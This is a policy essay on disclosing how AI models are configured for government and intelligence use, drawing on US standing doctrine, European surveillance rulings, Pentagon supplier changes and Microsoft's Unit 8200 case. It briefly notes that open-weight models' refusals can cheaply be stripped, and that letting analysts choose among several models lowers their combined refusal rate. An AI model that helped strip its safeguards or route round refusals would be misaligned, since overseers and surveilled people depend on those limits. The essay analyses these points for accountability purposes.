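Even a fully public rule can survive a lawsuit if the plaintiffs cannot show that winning would help them. The State Department requires visa applicants to disclose their social media history, and two documentary film organizations sued over the rule. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that they lost because they had not alleged that a favorable ruling would cure their injuries. An agency could similarly argue that a ruling against its use of an AI model would not help the plaintiffs.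 If a court struck down category 2, for example, the Office might give the same work to analysts or to another company's product.

### Suits decided in 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent ruling concerns surveillance of social media. Three labor unions, led by the United Auto Workers, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025. They allege that the government monitors what foreigners living legally in the country say online and threatens to punish them for views it dislikes. EFF, a digital rights group that represents the unions, says the program uses AI and other automated tools. The government asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the suit for lack of standing.

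According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, he refused to dismiss the case on 1 October 2026. He held that the unions could sue both for their members and for harm to themselves. In EFF's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the unions had described a program that covers every visa holder and permanent resident and is accompanied by repeated public threats. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Laird* and *Clapper*, they therefore did not have to prove that an official had selected any particular member. People singled out by a classified model that selects only a few hundred would have much less to support a lawsuit. The ruling lets the case proceed but does not decide whether the program is illegal.

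Some cases about Social Security and personnel data concern a different question, whether access to a person's records is itself an injury. In 2025 the Trump administration gave its cost-cutting team, DOGE, access to agencies' databases, and unions sued. Courthouse News reports that a Fourth Circuit panel at first found no concrete injury. In April the full court disagreed in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). It reasoned that "the unjustified intrusion upon the plaintiff's privacy is the harm", whether or not anyone misuses the data, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In July the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia let a similar suit go ahead in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), after the government conceded that the April ruling had rejected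 its argument.

The unions established standing, but the Fourth Circuit vacated their injunction. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal*, Judge Julius Richardson argued that privacy law protects people against targeted snooping, not "generalized access to a vast database". A lawyer for an intelligence agency could similarly argue that running a model over ten million files does not target anyone in particular. That argument is weaker once the model produces a profile of a named person, but that person would usually not know the profile exists.

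### Notice to people whom a model helped to identify

An agency could supply the missing proof by telling people that it had used a model on them. FISA already requires similar notice when the government intends to use evidence obtained from FISA surveillance, or derived from it, against someone in a trial or similar proceeding. The *Clapper* majority relied on this rule to show that somebody would eventually be able to challenge Section 702.

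The government's lawyer had told the justices that defendants would receive notice, but the Justice Department had not notified a single defendant about Section 702 surveillance in the five years since Congress passed the law. It had read the phrase "derived from" so narrowly that it saw no need to. It began sending notices in October 2013, after the lawyer learned of the practice and objected. Agron Hasbajrami, whom the FBI arrested in New York in 2011 for trying to support terrorists, received notice in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty. In a ruling published in January 2025, a federal judge found that the FBI should have had a warrant to search for his messages, but did not suppress the evidence.

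Officials can also avoid the duty by finding the evidence a second time, which lawyers call parallel construction. Reuters reported in 2013 that the Drug Enforcement Administration trained agents to do this with intelligence tips. Agents would have the police find a reason to stop a particular truck, then present the stop as the start of the investigation.

AI makes a notice rule easier to get around, because a model will more often suggest whom to investigate than produce evidence for a trial, so a law that covered only AI output used in court would miss most cases. A better rule would require notice whenever a model's output about a person contributed to a search, an arrest, a criminal charge, or the refusal of a visa or benefit, even if officials later confirmed the facts themselves. The notice could give the date and the category from the public summary. An inspector would enforce the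 rule by comparing the model's log with the agency's later actions.

The rule has drawbacks. Telling the woman that category 2 led to her search would reveal that the Office reads her brother's messages, so the agency would need to delay some notices until an operation ended. A judge would have to approve each delay so that it did not become permanent. A person whom the model flagged, but against whom nobody acted, would still get no notice.

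### A right to the summary itself

Congress could also pass a disclosure law under which being denied a document counts as the injury needed to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters asked the Federal Election Commission to treat a pro-Israel lobbying organization as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The commission declined. The Supreme Court held that the voters could sue because they had been denied information that would have helped them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the law, the organization had to make public. This injury was enough even though millions of other voters lacked the same information.

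Similarly, under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone refused a record can sue without showing any other harm. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) describes one such suit, filed for a news organization that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI. The organization doesn't have to claim that anyone used those tools on it.

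A statute could require each agency to publish a summary for every government configuration and let any member of the public sue if one was missing, so the woman could sue without proving anything about her brother.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits Congress's power to authorize lawsuits. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. The Supreme Court gave standing to the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses. The other 6,332 could not claim damages over the same false label because nobody outside the company had seen it in their files. A model's false label in a classified file might likewise not count as a legal injury until the agency shared it.

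Some of the TransUnion plaintiffs also complained that the company had sent them required information in the wrong format. The Court found no injury because they had not shown that the format affected them. But it distinguished *Akins* as a case about laws that entitle the whole public to information. A statute on AI summaries should therefore create a public right. A careful plaintiff would also name a consequence, such as being unable to question a candidate about a relaxed category.

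The wording of a disclosure law can determine who may sue under it. Federal law required agencies to publish privacy assessments of some new data collections, and EPIC sued when the Census Bureau added a citizenship question in 2018 without an adequate one. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2019 that EPIC lacked standing because the court read the law as protecting individuals' privacy, not giving the public a right to information. To avoid that result, Congress would need to state that the summary exists to inform the public. After *Fazaga*, it would also need to name the state secrets privilege if it wanted a judge to compare the summary with the full text in private. A successful plaintiff would then get an accurate summary, but no order to stop using the model.

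### Courts that do not require proof

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the state open mail and tap telephones without ever telling the people concerned. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that if people had to prove they had been watched, the state could escape review by keeping the surveillance secret. It accepted that the mere existence of such a law could make someone a victim entitled to bring a case. The lawyers still lost, because the court found the German safeguards adequate.

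*Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) made the test more exact. Roman Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, successfully challenged a requirement that mobile phone companies install equipment that let the security service listen to any call. Russian courts had rejected his claim because he could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone. The European court first asked whether the law could affect him, and found that it could because it covered every phone user. It then asked whether Russia offered an effective remedy. If a country offers one, the applicant has to show that something about their situation puts them at risk of surveillance. If it does not, the court will examine the law without requiring the applicant to show this.

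Under this test, category 2 could affect the woman because she writes to someone abroad. A published summary would help her more at the European Court of Human Rights than in a US court, because the European court would mostly require her to prove that the rule exists. But she would have to know about the rule, and the laws challenged in *Klass* and *Zakharov*, unlike a secret configuration, were public.

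Britain sends such claims to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which accepted a published summary of secret rules in *Liberty v GCHQ*. The tribunal can assume that an alleged practice exists and hear public argument on whether it would be lawful, while the agencies neither confirm nor deny it. It then checks their records in closed session. If the agencies treated a complainant unlawfully, the tribunal says so. It tells everyone else only that it has made no finding in their favor, which could mean that no agency watched them or that one did so lawfully. This largely answers the worry in *Clapper* that a terrorist could sue to find out whether he is under surveillance. Amnesty International won a finding from the tribunal that GCHQ had kept its emails too long, two years after its American branch lost *Clapper* for lack of proof.

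Complainants have to give some reason for their claims. After a campaign produced hundreds of claims, the tribunal ruled in 2016 that each person had to show why their situation put them at risk.

The United States has a similar system for foreigners. A 2022 executive order let people in approved countries, such as EU members, complain about American signals intelligence without showing that an agency had collected their data. Officials investigate, a special review court can check the result, and the complainant gets a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies surveillance. A comparable body for AI could take the woman's complaint, search Larkfield Analyst's log for her name and order the Office to delete an unlawful inference. The search would find nothing if the analyst had used a model that kept no log.

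## In-house, open-weight and substitute models

A law that made only developers publish would leave agencies ways around it. If Larkfield had to publish its summary, the Foreign Assessments Office could switch to a supplier with fewer conditions, train a licensed model further on its own secret files, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter without its developer's involvement. It could also buy a system that combines several companies' models, build its own model, or use a foreign one. How serious this objection is depends on who still knows the model's rules in each case and whether a law could make them publish those rules.

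### What replaced Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has already changed suppliers because Anthropic would not drop its two restrictions. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The figure could refer to systems, users or requests. Michael said that the Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's platform for sorting intelligence and planning strikes, had switched months earlier. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude. The substitutes are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon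 has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

The switch was harder than these statements suggest. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the Air Force told contractors in July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month told them to disregard it for now. The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos. A supplier with a much better model therefore has some bargaining power, but only until its rivals catch up. Michael wants several suppliers in any case, because the leading model changes often.

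The public knows less about the new suppliers' terms than it knew about Anthropic's two limits. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced in May, names eight companies and gives one condition, "lawful operational use". In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no other details of the contracts, and asked whether all eight companies had the same terms. She also noted that one of them, Reflection, had not publicly released any model. Readers of a summary of Reflection's government version would therefore have no public version to compare it with.

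Google's terms became known through the press. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The clause could permit mass surveillance with such oversight. Google also has no right to veto lawful operations.

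After a switch like this, the new developer still knows which model and filters it delivered, so a law covering every developer would apply to it. But it may know little about how the agency uses them. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that the version of ChatGPT for unclassified military work keeps its data inside its own environment.

### Training on classified data

Until 2026, models in classified settings could read secret documents but were not trained on them. In March, The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need security clearance to see it, and the first tests would use unclassified material. It is unclear whether the training has begun.

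Fine-tuning is difficult for any disclosure rule to cover because the change it makes to a model may never be written down. For example, a model fine-tuned on thousands of past intelligence reports could learn to infer people's religion from their travel without being instructed to. An auditor would find nothing about religion in the model's spec, and the agency would discover the new behavior only by retesting the model.

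Only cleared staff could run those tests, because a model trained on classified data might reveal it. MIT Technology Review, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned that surveillance reports could become embedded in the models. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) explain in *Mind the Gap* that attackers can extract training data from a model's answers alone. The test results can be published if they are only refusal rates. The developer's cleared employees would also know the results, but could not publish them without the government's permission.

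### Models that anyone can download

In June 2026 Palantir introduced a system that runs Nvidia's Nemotron models on networks with no outside connection. Agencies can train the models on their own data and own the resulting parameters, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*. Nvidia can describe the models it released, but it may not know how an agency has changed them.

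Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, estimates that stripping the safeguards from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. An agency could do the same to an American open-weight model over a weekend without needing a supplier's permission.

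License terms do little to prevent prohibited state use of open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called the use unauthorized, but it could not withdraw copies already downloaded. Within days Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors.

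Open-weight models have one advantage for disclosure. Unlike a consumer chatbot, a downloaded file doesn't change, so if a summary names the exact release, outsiders have a fixed baseline they can test for years.

### Integrators and in-house systems

An integrator such as Palantir connects models to an agency's data and builds the screens that analysts use. According to Stan, people who build applications on the platform choose which model to use. Each developer knows its own model, while the integrator and the agency know the prompts, the data connections and the choice of models.

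Letting an analyst choose among models can weaken the limits of every model. Suppose three models refuse 90, 80 and 50 percent of requests to profile residents. If they refuse independently, all three will refuse the same request only 36 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Even if they tend to refuse the same requests, the figure can't exceed 50 percent, the rate of the most permissive model. Accurate summaries from each developer would not include this combined rate. The agency or the integrator would have to report how often a request fails on every model available to the analyst.

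The configuration of an in-house model may be unknown to anyone outside the state. The public learned about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza, when *+972 Magazine* interviewed six intelligence officers in 2024. The army disputed their description, saying the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and no supplier had a summary of the configuration that could have helped settle the matter.

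In-house systems don't need to match the best commercial models. Khlaaf and colleagues note that a narrow model built for one military task can do that task better than a general one. They also criticize a 2023 US order, since revoked, that required reports only on models trained with more computing power than almost any model then used. A duty to publish should therefore depend on what an agency does with a model, whatever its size. An in-house model has no public version, so its summary would need to use a named general-access model from another developer as the baseline.

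### Foreign models and the House report

The foreign models most likely to matter to a US agency are those it doesn't know it has. The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 warns that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, and its assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

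Requiring Alibaba to make disclosures would have revealed almost nothing about these uses, even if American law could have enforced the requirement. The committees learned about them by requesting documents and briefings from the companies that ran the models.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Such a list would help an agency find a renamed model inside a contractor's software. The investigation focused on the origin of models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The list would also cover origin, so an American model with its refusals removed would pass. A public summary should name the original model and describe the changed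 behavior.

### Who could publish

| Route | Who still knows the configuration | Whom a law could require to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Another supplier | The agency and the new developer | Both |
| Licensed model trained on classified data | The agency and the developer's cleared staff | The agency, and the developer for the version before that training |
| Open-weight model | The agency and any contractor that adapted it | The agency and the contractor |
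| Integrator | The agency and the integrator, with each developer knowing its own model | All of them, each for its own part |
| In-house model | The agency | The agency |
| Foreign model | The agency, if it knows what it is running | The agency |

The agency appears in every row, so the duty should rest on the agency that deploys the system, whoever built it. The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies and not to companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept's lawsuit against the Pentagon produced more than 400 pages about four developers. Many pages were heavily redacted. The suit shows that the agency holds the records but won't release much of them unless a law specifies what it must publish.

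### Making the agency publish

GovAI's Chan thinks specs written by the organizations that adapt or deploy a model could be more useful than the developer's own. A developer serves many kinds of customer and is unlikely to write rules for one specialized field, while a deployer has more expertise and a stronger incentive. Chan leaves open whether deployers should have to write such specs. An intelligence agency has the expertise, since it knows far better than Larkfield how its analysts treat intercepted messages. But it mostly lacks the incentive, because the people in those messages are not its customers and can't go elsewhere.

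Governments could begin with procurement. Under guidance that Chan describes, US agencies may already ask suppliers about anything they did that affects the accuracy of a model's answers. A standard contract could also require each supplier and integrator to list its changes from the baseline, in a form the agency may publish. This would help agencies that don't know what they bought. But an agency that downloads a free model signs no contract with its developer, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't in a statute.

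A statute could cover every model that an agency's staff or contractors use in its work. Forethought considers this achievable in the United States because Congress passes defense and intelligence bills every year, and adding a provision to one of them is easier than passing a separate law. It also wants agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and the law to treat those logs as federal records, which agencies may not destroy without the National Archives' approval. If the statute bans spending on undisclosed systems, the ban has to cover the computers and staff that run them, since the model itself may cost nothing.

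Enforcement is still the weak point, because the agency would report on itself and could leave out a system. An inspector could look for omissions by comparing the published list with the agency's servers and their workload, which exist even when there is no invoice for a model. But an inspector can check only some of this, and an agency head may resist.

The developer's summary is a useful second source. If Larkfield lists the Office as a customer and the Office publishes nothing, a legislator knows what to ask about. If Larkfield lists two relaxed categories and the Office lists three, someone probably added the third after delivery, and Larkfield may not know. In the dispute over "minimal refusal rates" that The Intercept reported, OpenAI's denial at least showed readers that the government's first account might be wrong. In-house models have no second source, so they need the most frequent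 audits.

### Whether openness costs a supplier its customers

There is little evidence that disclosure alone drives away a government customer, though companies can object that a supplier that publishes its rules will lose business to one that doesn't. The Pentagon's migration seems to support that objection, and Warren suspected that the department was using its deals with other suppliers to push Anthropic into dropping its limits. But Anthropic lost the work because it refused to change its terms, and OpenAI kept the work after publishing parts of its contract. Protesters did gather near the Capitol within days, which might lead other companies to disclose less.

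When disclosure is voluntary, a supplier that discloses its rules could lose business to one that doesn't. For example, if an agency rates an open supplier's model at 80 out of 100 and a secretive supplier's at 77, but would give up 5 points of quality to avoid publishing a summary, it buys the worse model, because 80 minus 5 is less than 77. If the agency must publish the same summary whichever model it uses, the 5 points come off both and it buys the better one. A uniform rule on agencies therefore removes the reward for secrecy. It doesn't protect a supplier that insists on stricter limits, because the agency can still choose a more permissive model, though it would have to list what that model permits.

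Any exemption in the rule would restore the advantage. If the law covered purchased models but not downloaded ones, an agency could avoid it with Nemotron and a small team of engineers. Exempting small suppliers would be a mistake for the same reason. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes how generals began calling small defense startups after Anthropic's removal. Forethought concedes that rules may slow the government's adoption of AI and prefers rules that barely reduce capability. Publishing a summary should meet that condition, because the agency can deploy the same model with the same abilities. Most of the delay would come from testing what the model refuses, which a careful agency would do anyway.

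## When the customer is a foreign or authoritarian government

A uniform rule on agencies does not bind foreign agencies. A legislature could make the invented Foreign Assessments Office publish a summary whichever model it used, but it could not make the security service of the country where the woman's brother lives do the same. If Larkfield sold that service a model, Larkfield would be the only party that domestic law could require to publish anything.

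Larkfield's obligations to the people of that country would depend on their institutions. If the country is a democratic ally, its parliament, courts and newspapers can use a public summary much as those at home can, so Larkfield should publish the same summary in their language and give their oversight committee the same access to the full text. For a national version of a consumer chatbot in a country that censors some subjects, the developer adds restrictions instead of relaxing them, so a list of relaxed behaviors would be empty. The summary needs one list of the subjects the model avoids and another of any content the developer added. The hardest case is a security service that answers to no electorate, because the people it watches have no safe way to object.

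Whether the people a model affects can vote out those who use it is a better test of accountability than whether the country holds elections. Israel's army answers to an elected government, but it reportedly stored in bulk the phone calls of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, who can't vote in Israeli elections. By this test, even the Foreign Assessments Office is unaccountable to the brother.

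### National versions and country partnerships

Through its OpenAI for Countries program, OpenAI set out to pursue 10 national or regional projects as a first phase. In February 2026 it published rules for adapting ChatGPT to a country. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises that when the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to label anything it adds. Localization may change the language or tone, but not the facts or their balance. The one pilot OpenAI named was for students in Estonia.

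On the same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version fine-tuned for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI's post did not name this project. OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for the government's use. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Residents would still get the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. It is unclear whether OpenAI has delivered the government version.

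The labeling promise covers only OpenAI's consumer products, so an official who asks the government version about a jailed critic might get a slanted answer with no label. OpenAI's red-line principles still apply, but outsiders can't see how the company interprets them for this customer.

In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, on government services, energy, investment and education. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) relies on the UAE's state news agency for its account. In the first pilot, AI will help with regulatory checks on food imports while officials keep the final decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*,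 that the partnership had begun early in the year. The disclosure was voluntary, but it came months after the partnership began and described services instead of the model's rules, which puts it near Level 1.

Chile's agreement gives even less detail, though Chileans are better placed to ask for more. OpenAI announced the memorandum on 17 November, with plans to train civil servants and help startups. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the memorandum is non-binding and leaves the details for later.

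Other American companies have sold widely in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi Government (2026) announced in July that 35,000 of its civil servants had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In November 2025, xAI and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, announced plans for a large data center and the use of the Grok chatbot across Saudi Arabia. The customers and suppliers volunteered this news, which is good publicity for both.

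Chinese developers often export models by releasing them for anyone to download. A government that downloads Alibaba's Qwen does not have to tell anyone. K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in 2025, is a rare case in which the makers named Qwen as the base. Downloaded models can still carry Chinese censorship. Outsiders who tested DeepSeek's R1 found that it avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square killings even on foreign computers. The American company Perplexity later retrained a copy to answer them.

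Surveillance equipment is harder to trace. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries using AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 using American technology. The two industries also overlap. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) lists Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs, among Microsoft's past cloud customers.

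### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dealings with Israel's defense ministry show how a published prohibition works when the customer is a foreign army. In May 2025, after press reports and employee complaints, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

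On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by the business and human rights think tank IHRB, quotes the unit's internal description, "a million calls an hour", and cites sources who said the recordings had helped to plan airstrikes.

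Microsoft's standard terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians. Fifty days after the article, Microsoft's president announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's privacy rules forbid opening customers' files, so it relied on its own business records, which showed, for example, how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

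The public ban was useful because it meant that the leak exposed a breach, which Microsoft had to answer for. But Microsoft's own checks had missed it, and the Palestinians affected learned about it from journalists.

Microsoft had promised to publish the factual findings of its second review, but its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, adds few facts to Smith's message. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the stored data and that the summary omits the staff departures at Microsoft Israel. IHRB reports that the subsidiary's general manager left and that Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management. IHRB also suggests that the first review failed partly because employees in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, had concealed what they knew. Investor Advocates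 for Social Justice objects that the summary doesn't address whether the army used the recordings to choose targets.

Microsoft committed to stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, and it opened a channel for anonymous reports from employees. It will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, as Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. This last change could matter most, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know exactly what a customer is doing but be unable to tell headquarters without breaking that country's law.

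The cutoff affected only part of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military. Investor Advocates for Social Justice counts at least 635 active subscriptions with the military. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* cites intelligence sources who said that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. EFF notes that Amazon and Google also serve the ministry and have been less responsive than Microsoft.

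### What companies are already expected to do

The main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, companies should respect human rights whether or not the local government does. A company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm that it causes, contributes to or is linked to through its customers, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and explaining publicly how it is dealing with the harm. It should publish enough for outsiders to judge its response, but it may withhold facts that would endanger staff or the people affected, or that are legitimate business secrets. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) adds that, in conflict areas, a company that lacks the influence to prevent harm should consider ending the relationship.

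The Principles are not law, and they set no format. For a developer that adapts a model for a foreign police force, due diligence would mean asking, before the sale, what the force could do with each relaxed behavior. A public summary could serve as the explanation that the Principles call for.

Export rules are closer to law but cover less. In voluntary guidance issued in 2020, the US State Department asks sellers of surveillance products to examine the buyer's laws and human rights record, write safeguards into the contract and keep checking after the sale. Under a 2021 EU regulation, exporters must notify the authorities if they learn that a cyber-surveillance product is meant for internal repression, and the European Commission must report on license applications by product and destination. But the regulation covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose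 model that is good at working out who knows whom probably falls outside it, although a version fine-tuned on intercepted calls might be covered.

Reports on government removal requests are a better model for localized chatbots. Google has published such reports since 2010, giving the number of requests from each country and how often it complied. Counting requests works for web pages but is not enough for chatbots, because one demand to avoid a subject could block a million answers. A developer should therefore list each subject it was told to avoid, the law the government cited and the date of the change. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes how the company responds to outside notices about unlawful content, but OpenAI does not appear to publish a list of government demands to change ChatGPT's answers.

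Many governments that buy AI could not force vendors to provide such a list. Adams and colleagues found that where countries had an active framework on a policy area, it was binding in 22 percent of cases in the Global South and 58 percent in the North. In a foreword to their index, the foundation president Vilas Dhar blames a lack of bargaining power, since these countries have to regulate technologies they depend on and can't replace.

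### Who could use a summary

Suppose the brother's country has no elections, and Larkfield publishes this invented entry about its interior ministry:

> The ministry's model analyzes residents' intercepted messages and infers whom they know, which Tern 4 refuses to do. It declines questions about the ruling family's finances, which Tern 4 answers. Larkfield's head of safety and the ministry's legal director approved both changes. The ministry is subject to every prohibition that applies to Larkfield's other customers. Larkfield cannot see how the ministry uses the model.

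One of those prohibitions bans profiling residents based on lawful protest. If protest is illegal in the ministry's country, the ban doesn't protect protesters. OpenAI's principles for national security work have the same weakness, because they oppose retaliation for the "lawful exercise of rights". A prohibition meant for every customer has to define the protected conduct without relying on local law, for example as peaceful protest.

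The brother could hardly complain to the ministry, but exiles could warn people at home that software may now trace their contacts. They could also ask the public chatbot the same questions from inside and outside the country and publish the differences. Legislators in Larkfield's country could summon its head of safety, who is subject to their laws, and ask why the company approved the first change. Naming the ministry's legal director would achieve much less, because no independent body can question that official.

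Investors have some influence too. At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, a proposal for a report on its data operations in human rights hotspots won 27.48 percent of the votes, and one on the effectiveness of its due diligence won 26.34 percent, according to Microsoft. Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the report on countries with human rights concerns (Adomaitis, *Norway wealth fund to vote for human rights report at Microsoft AGM*) but voted against the due diligence proposal (Skjeseth 2025, *Norway*). Shareholders will vote on a new version of the due diligence proposal on 8 December 2026, and its sponsors now hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. The new proposal, published by the Catholic organization IPJC (2026), concerns whether Microsoft's processes prevent misuse by customers. A standard summary for each government customer would let investors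 compare companies, but investors can only press for change, and most have so far voted no.

### Objections to publishing

Local secrecy law may forbid a company to describe what it built for a ministry. The company can reduce the conflict by publishing the prohibitions it applies to all customers, which are its own rules, not state secrets. It can also make disclosure of the categories of rules governing the ministry's use a condition of sale. If the ministry refuses, the company learns something important about the customer before delivering anything. This approach fails for existing contracts, where disclosure that breaks the law could lead to prosecution.

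Employees in the country would face that prosecution first. In September 2021, Russian officials threatened to prosecute local staff of Google and Apple, and the companies removed an opposition voting app from their stores. Larkfield could publish from headquarters, name no local employees and keep local staff out of the decision, but a government that wants hostages may prosecute them anyway. The UN Principles allow a company to withhold details that would endanger staff. A company that can't protect its staff should move them before it publishes, or do without an office there.

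A customer that dislikes disclosure can also turn to a less open supplier, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. The equal-treatment remedy for domestic agencies doesn't work here because no legislature can bind every supplier in the world, but a government could bind its own exporters. The US Commerce Department already supports OpenAI's work in Chile through its American SI Exports Program and could make a public summary a condition of that support. American companies would then compete on equal terms with one another, though not with a Chinese model that anyone can download.

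The most serious objection is that a summary can make an abusive service look well governed. Microsoft's statement in May 2025 had this effect, though without any intent to deceive. Readers could easily take "no evidence" as proof of innocence, even though the company had not been able to look. The last sentence of the invented entry is meant to prevent this misreading, and it should come first for any customer whose conduct the company can't check. The ministry should also have no right to quote the summary as an endorsement.

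### Refusing to sell

Even an honest summary has little value if no independent person will read the full text or investigate a breach. When the customer is a security service under those conditions, refusing to sell is usually the better choice. OpenAI's principles state that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use, yet they leave room for some allies that are not democracies. A strict reading of the oversight requirement would rule out sales to a secret police force that only the country's ruler supervises.

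The service could probably find another model, but it would also lose the vendor's engineering support. According to IHRB, *The Guardian* alleged that Microsoft had given Israeli intelligence units about 19,000 hours of such support during the war, worth $10 million. A service that runs a downloaded model has to find that expertise elsewhere. Outsiders can also check a refusal to sell more easily than a prohibition on certain uses, because a single invoice would disprove the refusal.

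Refusing to provide the product makes less sense when it is a censored consumer chatbot. If ChatGPT tells a user that local law prevents it from answering a question about gay rights, the user learns about the law and can look elsewhere. Withdrawing the product would also take away its help with everything else. If the law banned the notice as well, the developer would be censoring in secret, and leaving would become the better choice.

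A developer can't easily serve a country's hospitals and schools while refusing its security service if the same people run both. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to Albergotti. A contract with a company like G42 would have to name the agencies that may use the model, and the developer would need enough access to account records to notice when another agency started using it.
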